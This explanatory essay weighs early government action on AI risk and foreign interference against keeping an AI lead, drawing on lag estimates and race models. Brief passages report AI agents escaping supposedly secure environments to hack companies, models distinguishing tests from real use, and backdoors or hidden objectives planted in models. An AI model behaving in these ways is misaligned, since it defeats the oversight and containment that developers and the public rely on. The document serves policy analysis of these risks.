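# How governments weigh early action on AI safety and foreign interference against keeping pace in AI

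## What choice do governments face?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, in any country, access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. It covered even the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. In its letter, the department cited national security without giving details. The government has since lifted the restrictions on Fable 5.

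Governments can act against the gravest risks of AI before anyone has proved them and risk slowing their own industry, or they can wait for proof and risk the harm coming first. The choice is harder because other countries face it at the same time. A government that worries about a dangerous model also worries that a rival will build a similar one sooner, sell it abroad or put it into its armed forces. Fear of foreign states is therefore a reason both to guard and restrict AI and to build it quickly.

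### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. Few organisations can build one. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Developers in the United States and China produced nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024.

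Adoption is the use of AI by firms, public services and armed forces, as distinct from building the models. A country can fall behind in one while doing well in the other. Bengio and colleagues found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A rule that slows building need not slow adoption, or the reverse, because a testing requirement for frontier models applies to a handful of developers and a rule about AI in hospitals applies to the users.

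Early action is a government measure taken before a harm has occurred or been fully proved. Such measures vary widely in how much they affect companies. Pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities, may leave the product unchanged. An export control, which requires a government licence to supply certain goods or technology to foreigners, can shut companies out of a market.

Foreign interference is covert, deceptive or coercive action by a foreign state against another country's politics, institutions or technology. Those three terms come from Public Safety Canada's *Understanding foreign interference*, whose examples include the theft of technology and know-how as well as election meddling. They exclude ordinary influence, such as open lobbying, negotiation and public argument, which Public Safety Canada regards as a normal part of international affairs. The Australian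 Department of Home Affairs, in *Defining foreign interference*, likewise does not object to influence that is "open and transparent". A Chinese company that openly sells a cheap model is therefore not interfering, and neither is an American vice president who tells a European audience that its rules are too strict, although either may change policy more than a spy does.

Governments treated foreign interference as a grave threat before today's AI systems existed. In Executive Order 13848 (2018), the White House took early action by declaring a national emergency over foreign interference in elections, while stating that there was no evidence that a foreign power had ever altered the outcome of a US election. In Australia, espionage and foreign interference overtook terrorism as the main security concern in the 2020s, according to the country's security service, ASIO (2025), although the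 terrorism threat level rose again in 2024.

### What governments fear

Foreign interference using AI takes four main forms. The most familiar is the influence operation, an organised and usually disguised effort to shift opinion or votes in another country. AI makes content for these operations cheap to produce. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. In early 2026, however, they found that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread.

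A rival can also steal or copy the models themselves. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. A rival can copy some of a model's ability without a break-in through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anyone with an account can collect those answers. Distillation becomes interference when a state is behind it and the customer hides who is asking.

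Spies can work through insiders, who already have access that an outside hacker would have to gain. SBS reported in *'Little did they know': ASIO boss reveals spy confrontation* that ASIO had foiled a plot in which foreign spies groomed several Australians for months to "betray their country". The case has no known link to AI, but spies could use the same method against any employer with valuable secrets. An insider at an AI company could steal a model's weights, or could plant a backdoor during development that triggers particular behaviour under certain conditions. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has yet established that tampering is feasible in practice.

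Dependence on a rival's AI systems is another concern. A small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Dependence becomes interference only when the supplier's government exploits it covertly, such as by slanting a model's answers, or coercively, by threatening to cut off access. Such security worries led to calls in Western countries to ban the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, according to the research institute ORF Middle East, even though users can run the model on their own machines without sending their data abroad.

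The gravest safety risks do not require a hostile state, although a hostile state can make use of some of them:

- Cyberattack: AI can find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, and in November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort of an intrusion.
- Biological weapons: a model with expert knowledge could help a novice make one, a possibility that several companies could not exclude for models they released in 2025.
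- Loss of human control: AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain, an outcome that some experts find implausible and others consider a possible route to human extinction.

These descriptions follow Bengio and colleagues, who judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) have since reported, in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, that AI agents (systems that act with little human direction) at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. These incidents fall far short of a permanent loss of control, but they happened outside laboratory tests.

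### Two ways to be wrong

A government can err in either direction, and different people pay for it.

| Error | Who bears the cost | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too early | AI companies and their customers at first; later the public, which gets useful AI late, and the state, if a rival pulls ahead | Usually, by repeal. But lost time may not come back, and a poor rule can become entrenched |
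| Acting too late | People outside the company and often outside the country; also the industry, if an accident turns the public against it | Sometimes. Engineers can patch software, but nobody can recall published weights, revive the dead or count on regaining lost control |

The middle column helps to explain why the market does not make this choice for governments. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, so a developer's accounts understate them, and a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Companies bear the costs of early action directly and can describe them to ministers in detail. The future victims of a late decision do not yet know who they are, and neither do the people who would have gained from a product that a bad rule kept off the market.

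### Why proof comes late

Governments must choose between acting on limited evidence about AI's risks and waiting for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting may leave society exposed to the risks in the meantime.

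The delay has several causes. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Developers keep private much of what they know about their training data and the problems that came up. Major laws take years to draft and negotiate, while the best systems improve from month to month. Some rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold does not count.

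The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues judge that the evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities is now robust. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, governments have only modelling, laboratory studies and theory to guide them.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two kinds of response. Some frameworks specify safeguards in advance and bring them into force when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. If nobody knows whether a model is safe, the first approach lets the developer release it, while the second delays the release.

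Governments face this choice with other technologies too. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what became known as the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects emerge only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and work it into social and economic life. These steps also make the technology hard to change.

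Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct later, since better forecasts might never come. The methods Genus and Stirling draw from his work include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has developed in nearly the opposite way, with a few enormous models and enormous data centres.

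It also shortens the sequence he described. Each new frontier model is a young technology with partly unknown abilities, but it enters an industry that already serves about a billion people. Developers can control an open-weight model until the day they release it, but after that anyone may download its weights and the model can't be recalled.

### The race argument and the case for early action

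The race argument is the claim that a country that slows down for safety gives the advantage to a less careful rival. In its strongest form, it is about safety as much as power. If AI will decide much of every country's economic and military strength, and several countries can build it, then restraint by one of them changes who builds a dangerous model first and how careful that builder is, but doesn't keep the model from being built. A country whose best models are ahead of its rivals' can use some of that lead time for testing and has more say over the standards that others adopt, so giving up the lead for the sake of caution may leave it less able to be cautious later. A lead also helps a country defend itself, because a system that can find software flaws for attackers can find the same flaws for the people who have to repair them.

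Supporters of keeping pace also argue that delay harms patients and workers who get useful tools late, and that rules written now would rest on guesses. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House argued that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). A government that considers safety important can still accept this reasoning if it expects that other countries will not match its restraint. Researchers can vary that assumption in formal models of races.

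The case for early action begins with harms that cannot be undone. Safeguards against them take time to build, because testers need staff, methods and access to the models, and emergency teams need practice. A government that waits until the danger is plain will start too late. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks. A lack of proof of danger is also little reassurance when the tests that might supply it are unreliable. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international review, said several concerns "were only theoretical until this year" in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

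This case, too, can appeal to people who care chiefly about winning. Egan and colleagues want American leadership in AI, and they fear that a catastrophe would provoke a public backlash like the one after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which they say set nuclear energy back by decades. A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the weights. Early action does not have to mean a ban. Under the measures they propose, which are closer to Collingridge's correctable decisions, governments would watch new capabilities closely, prepare policies that officials can bring in quickly, and rehearse the response to an incident. On diplomacy, Kraus similarly warns that leaders who do nothing now may later have to scramble without the institutions or mutual trust that a joint response needs.

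Much of the disagreement is over facts, such as how long a given rule delays a developer, how large the developer's lead is, whether the rival would be more reckless, and whether a warning would come in time to act on it.

Distrust makes these questions harder to discuss. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described how industry and parts of the US defence establishment had used the race with China to resist antitrust and privacy laws. It cited Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included the line that a break-up of Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". Many Republicans, by contrast, suspect that "AI safety" is a polite name for left-wing social policy. Kraus cites Senator Ted Cruz, who in April 2025 accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards that amounted to censorship on race and gender.

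### From "safety" to "opportunity" and "security"

Between 2023 and 2025, official language shifted from safety towards economic opportunity and security. In 2023 Britain held its AI Safety Summit, and the G7 group of rich democracies produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats. Risk was still prominent at the Seoul summit of 2024. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, concentrated on economic opportunity, and US Vice President JD Vance told it that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, with a new task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In June the G7 issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, by Kraus's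 count, never used the word "safety", and NATO called on its members to "win the technology adoption race". The move from "safety" to "security" also changed the meaning somewhat. ORF Middle East defines safety as concerning unintended faults that arise within AI systems, and security as concerning outsiders who attack or misuse them. Kraus attributes much but not all of the shift to the Trump administration, because France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, so that European companies could compete.

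## How large is the leading country's lead, and what would a delay cost?

American companies have built the most capable public AI models since 2023. Most recent estimates put Chinese companies three to eight months behind. Early government action that slowed American companies by three months could use up all of a three-month lead, but less than half of an eight-month one.

### Measuring the gap in models

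CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It adapted item response theory, a statistical method from exam marking, treating AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions (CAISI, 2026). Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

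On the resulting scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scores 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task where DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI converted points into months by finding the American model that DeepSeek V4 most resembled. This was GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time.

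The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. It uses the index to compare countries and to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also compares open-weight and closed models, using data from METR, an organisation that measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human.

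*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Raschka chose it over the company's Intelligence Index because the tests in that index change from version to version. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a public closed model had scored as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

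Two publications give separate estimates for hacking ability: Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Source and period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
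| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open and closed weights | 4 months on average; 8 index points |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed weights, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and public closed models | 93 days; 31 index points |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed weights, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, November 2026 | Open and closed weights, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

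### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests makes the largest difference to estimates of the lead. V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, and eight months behind on CAISI's. It came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one set of mathematics problems. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions can leak into training data. Public tests also become too easy to show a lead once every model scores near the maximum.

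*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, so it has a stake in the result, but it committed to its tests before it saw the scores.

The size of the lag also depends on how it is defined. Companies release models in steps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can count back to the nearest American model above or below the Chinese one, or draw smooth trend lines through both countries' results. Raschka counts back to the first model at or above the Chinese model's score, which tends to shorten the lag. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when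 Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although its score had not changed.

A gap in index points does not convert neatly into months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the eight-point gap between open and closed models would equal nearly seven months, but the measured lag is four months. One likely reason is that a big new American release widens the points gap at once, while the time lag grows only one day at a time. Percentages can mislead even more. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, but that figure does not show how long the gap would take to close.

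The gap between open and closed models also only approximates the gap between China and the United States. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, but a Chinese company can sell access to a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so measuring from the release of the weights slightly overstates China's lag.

No estimate covers companies' unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, the true American lead would be longer than the public one, unless Chinese companies also have unreleased models that are just as far ahead of their released ones.

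The lead also differs between abilities, which a single number doesn't show. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored only five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, a gap of about four months at the usual pace. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability, including how well it could build a working attack from a known software flaw (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A government deciding about dangerous abilities should give more weight to tests of those abilities, and to unpublished tests, than to a general index. Both kinds of test tend to show a longer lead than the three months in Raschka's comparison.

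### Computing power and adoption

A country's lead in models can differ from its lead in the things that produce or use them. Investment is a rough guide to computing power because developers spend so much of it on chips and data centres. Caixin Global reports that private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion, the highest of any country. It also reports that the Stanford index includes 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, a much wider margin than 2.7%. China leads in some of the index's other measures, including robots and top research papers, of which it has 41%.

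China has a strength in adoption that rankings of the best model don't measure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, although much of that use is hard to track. The committee says businesses choose these models because they are cheap, customisable and perform near the frontier, and because no American open-weight model competes on both price and quality.

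Figures on price and quality fit that account. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. China therefore led the United States by about three months among models that anyone may download. A pause in training new frontier models would not directly affect this competition, because customers are choosing among models that already exist.

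### What a pause would use up

Simple arithmetic shows how a pause would affect the lead. Suppose the leading country is *L* months ahead and stops making progress for *d* months. If the follower continued at its usual pace, it would gain *d* months. But suppose that a share *k* of the follower's progress depends on copying the leader, and that this share stops when the leader stops. The follower then gains only *d*(1 − *k*) months, and the remaining lead is

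*L* − *d*(1 − *k*).

If a country with a six-month lead pauses for three months, its lead shrinks to three months when the follower copies nothing (*k* = 0), and to four and a half months when half the follower's progress depends on copying (*k* = 0.5). The table below repeats this calculation for leads at the low and high ends of recent estimates, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Lead before the pause | Lead after 3 months, *k* = 0 | Lead after 3 months, *k* = 0.5 | Pause that ends the lead, *k* = 0 | Pause that ends the lead, *k* = 0.5 |
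|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 5 months | 6.5 months | 8 months | 16 months |

The size of the lead matters more than copying in a three-month pause, but less in a pause that lasts years. After a two-year stop, an eight-month lead would survive only if more than two-thirds of China's progress depended on copying, and a three-month lead only if more than seven-eighths did.

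These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that every leading American company stops both its research and its releases. If the companies kept improving models in private, they would move further ahead while depriving the follower of new material. The results also assume that the follower keeps a steady pace, neither slowing down in response nor using the pause to catch up faster.

The assumption most likely to fail is that copying stops as soon as a pause begins. A follower six months behind could spend a short pause copying the models the leader published in those six months. The true result would then be closer to the columns for *k* = 0.

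How large is *k*? In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training exercises, espionage and the use of American models in research. Only some of it belongs in *k*, because smuggled chips keep working when American laboratories stop, whereas distillation eventually runs out of better models to copy.

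The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, notes that Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies. One of them, MiniMax, reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that new models are more useful to copy than old ones.

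But these are one company's allegations against its competitors, and they count questions and answers, not the ability a copier gained from them. Anthropic attributed more than 28 million exchanges to Alibaba and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmark scores alone cannot separate them from the effects of distillation. The evidence makes a *k* of zero implausible but does not support any particular number.

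### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

In this arithmetic, *d* is lost progress, which can be much shorter than the calendar delay. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate was that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

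The effect is so small because most of the work that leads to later models continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still test ideas on existing models and in smaller experiments, and the postponed run can use what they learn. The company does lose the use of the new model for six weeks.

A rule that applies to research has a larger effect. Under one proposal, a company that finishes a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even a 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. This effect is far larger than that of the single six-week delay, because the wait recurs with every new model. These estimates are medians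 from wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

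If the estimate for the six-week delay is right, the race argument is a weak objection to such delays. Losing three days would cut Raschka's 93-day lead to 90, even if China copied nothing. But the delay would also give the public little extra time before dangerous capabilities arrive, and Lifland considers it far too small. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far too short for the United States to do this alone. All these figures come from a simulation of how AI might speed up AI research, so they are better for showing what its assumptions imply than for predicting dates.

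### Does the first country stay ahead?

Losing a few months would matter far more if the first country to reach a certain capability kept its advantage permanently. That could happen if AI systems took over AI research. Better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones, so a lead of the same number of months would represent more and more progress. If research moved at five times the present pace, a three-month lead would equal 15 months of progress at today's rate. That might be enough for the leader to overwhelm a rival's defences before the rival caught up.

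Some people who want slower AI progress also worry about who develops the technology first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but also warned that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, but thinks the United States should resume, as slowly as it can without losing, if talks with China fail and China races ahead.

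The argument also has a commercial version. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, and notes that revenue attracts further investment. An Interconnects review of open models adds that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up.

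So far, followers have matched each new capability within months or a few years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared open and closed models on the benchmarks of each period, because any fixed set of tests eventually becomes too easy. On the benchmarks of its period, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the open Llama 2 scored 39.9. By December 2024, China's DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. AISI estimates that open models' lag in hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had shrunk to four to seven months by July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, in three of AISI's simulated networks.

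The top closed models' advantage in computing power has not widened their lead over open models either, at least on benchmarks. Lambert found this "surprising", according to a summary by 4o4-ai. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though such trends seldom hold for long. Lambert also considers closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, so benchmarks may understate the closed models' lead.

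The United States has therefore stayed ahead overall without keeping any one measured capability to itself for long. This is good evidence that being first to an ordinary capability does not give a lasting advantage. It is weaker evidence about automated research, because people still did most of the research in the years it covers. Even if the leader automated research first, the follower could do the same a few months later, perhaps with a copied model, and the outcome would depend on what the leader did with those months. Defenders can already use this gap, which AISI treats as advance notice of when a capability will become available without the safeguards that closed developers can apply.

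Customers' habits may last longer than a technical lead. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American security. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that small and rural carriers kept buying it anyway because it was cheap and worked well enough. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars.

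## Does competition between states make AI less safe?

Competition makes AI less safe in most formal models, because a state that fears losing a race has a reason to take fewer precautions. The models differ on the effect of a larger lead, which can give the leader room to be careful but can also make the state that is behind more reckless.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

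Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader's capability is higher by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

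- Let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- Overtake. To make up for its lower capability, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and can expect almost *s* − Δ.

The follower has no reason to overtake if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the follower would gain by reducing its own safety to overtake it.

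If the leader's advantage Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The follower then expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win and just under 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader's advantage then doubled to 0.4, the leader could choose complete safety without being overtaken.

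In this model, a larger lead and less hostility both make the winner safer. The model expresses the lead as Δ, which compares the leader's advantage with the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution, rather than counting months. If complete safety took two extra years, a six-month lead would give a Δ of 0.25, but if it took ten, the same lead would give only 0.05. The American lead of three to eight months is therefore a comfortable margin if precautions add little time, but a very thin one if they add a lot.

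### Is it safer if rivals know less?

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to conclude that information makes the race more dangerous. A team can respond to a close race by cutting corners only if it knows the race is close. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows both.

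The ranking can change when the teams are less hostile and precautions matter more than capability. With *e* = 0.4 and capabilities between 0 and 0.4, the risk is 67% if everyone knows both capabilities and 81% if each team knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows either capability. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) likewise found that information about rivals can have opposite effects, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart and have more reason to hurry when they discover they are close.

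A more recent model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), supports openness. It has two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. If a company can hide its latest capabilities until it releases them, mutual restraint becomes harder, because a company that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The 2013 model cannot show this effect because each team chooses its safety level only once. The newer model is closer to how AI developers work, since they train and release AI systems repeatedly and adjust to one another. Governments that want restraint therefore have more reason to require disclosure than the 2013 result suggests.

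### When a larger lead helps

In the 2013 model, a follower that doesn't overtake the leader does nothing, so it can't cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, fills this important gap with a model in which a follower that stays behind can cause one. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide in each period whether to wait, deploy a weaker version that they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

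If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower's technology is too weak to have much chance, the follower waits, so a clear lead is safer than a tie. But if hostility is high and the follower's technology might work, the follower gambles on it before learning to use it safely. The risk then falls if the follower catches up, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. Stafford and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, whether the follower gambles depends on hostility multiplied by the performance of the weaker technology.

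A lead can therefore be most dangerous when it is moderate, because the follower is too far behind to win safely but close enough to win by taking risks. Chinese developers seem closer to this position than to having no chance of winning, since they are months behind and build models that businesses worldwide use. If so, the level of hostility between the two governments would matter more than whether the lead is four months or seven.

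Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar split between leader and follower. In their model, two states each choose either to race to build superintelligence, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or to pause to make their work safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. In a disaster, both states lose *C*, which may be larger than 1. The table applies their formulas to a case with moderate uncertainty about which state would win.

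| What the states do | *C* if they are level | *C* if the leader's advantage is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 0.76 | Below 0.70 |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | 0.70 to 1.57 |
| Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | 0.76 to 2.16 | Never |
| Both pause, and no other outcome is stable | Above 2.16 | Above 1.57 |

A lead makes the leading state more willing to pause, but it doesn't necessarily make the world safer, because the follower may keep racing. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader is willing to pause alone once the loss from a disaster reaches 0.70, whereas a state level with its rival would do so only at 2.16. The follower has less to lose from gambling, so it keeps racing until the loss reaches 1.57. Above that it pauses too, because it can expect the leader to pause. If the leader raced, the follower would keep racing until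 the loss reached 3.63.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a ban on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, but readers can check the algebra and substitute their own numbers. The conclusion depends heavily on *C*, which nobody can measure.

Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can behave in the same way, with the follower racing while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle. In the model, two equally advanced companies would do better by slowing down together if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is greater than the yearly profit growth they would give up. For example, if racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year and safety research supports half that pace, they would do better by slowing down together when racing carries an effective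 risk of more than 5% a year. At intermediate levels of risk, however, both racing and restraint are stable, so companies that would gain from restraint may still race.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if the other won't. A promise of restraint does little in a prisoner's dilemma unless someone can enforce it, whereas in a stag hunt each side wants to keep the promise as long as it believes the other will.

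Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research institute RAND, show how one game turns into the other. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks) gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of finishing first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

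(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game of the stag-hunt kind when *c* is larger than the left side.

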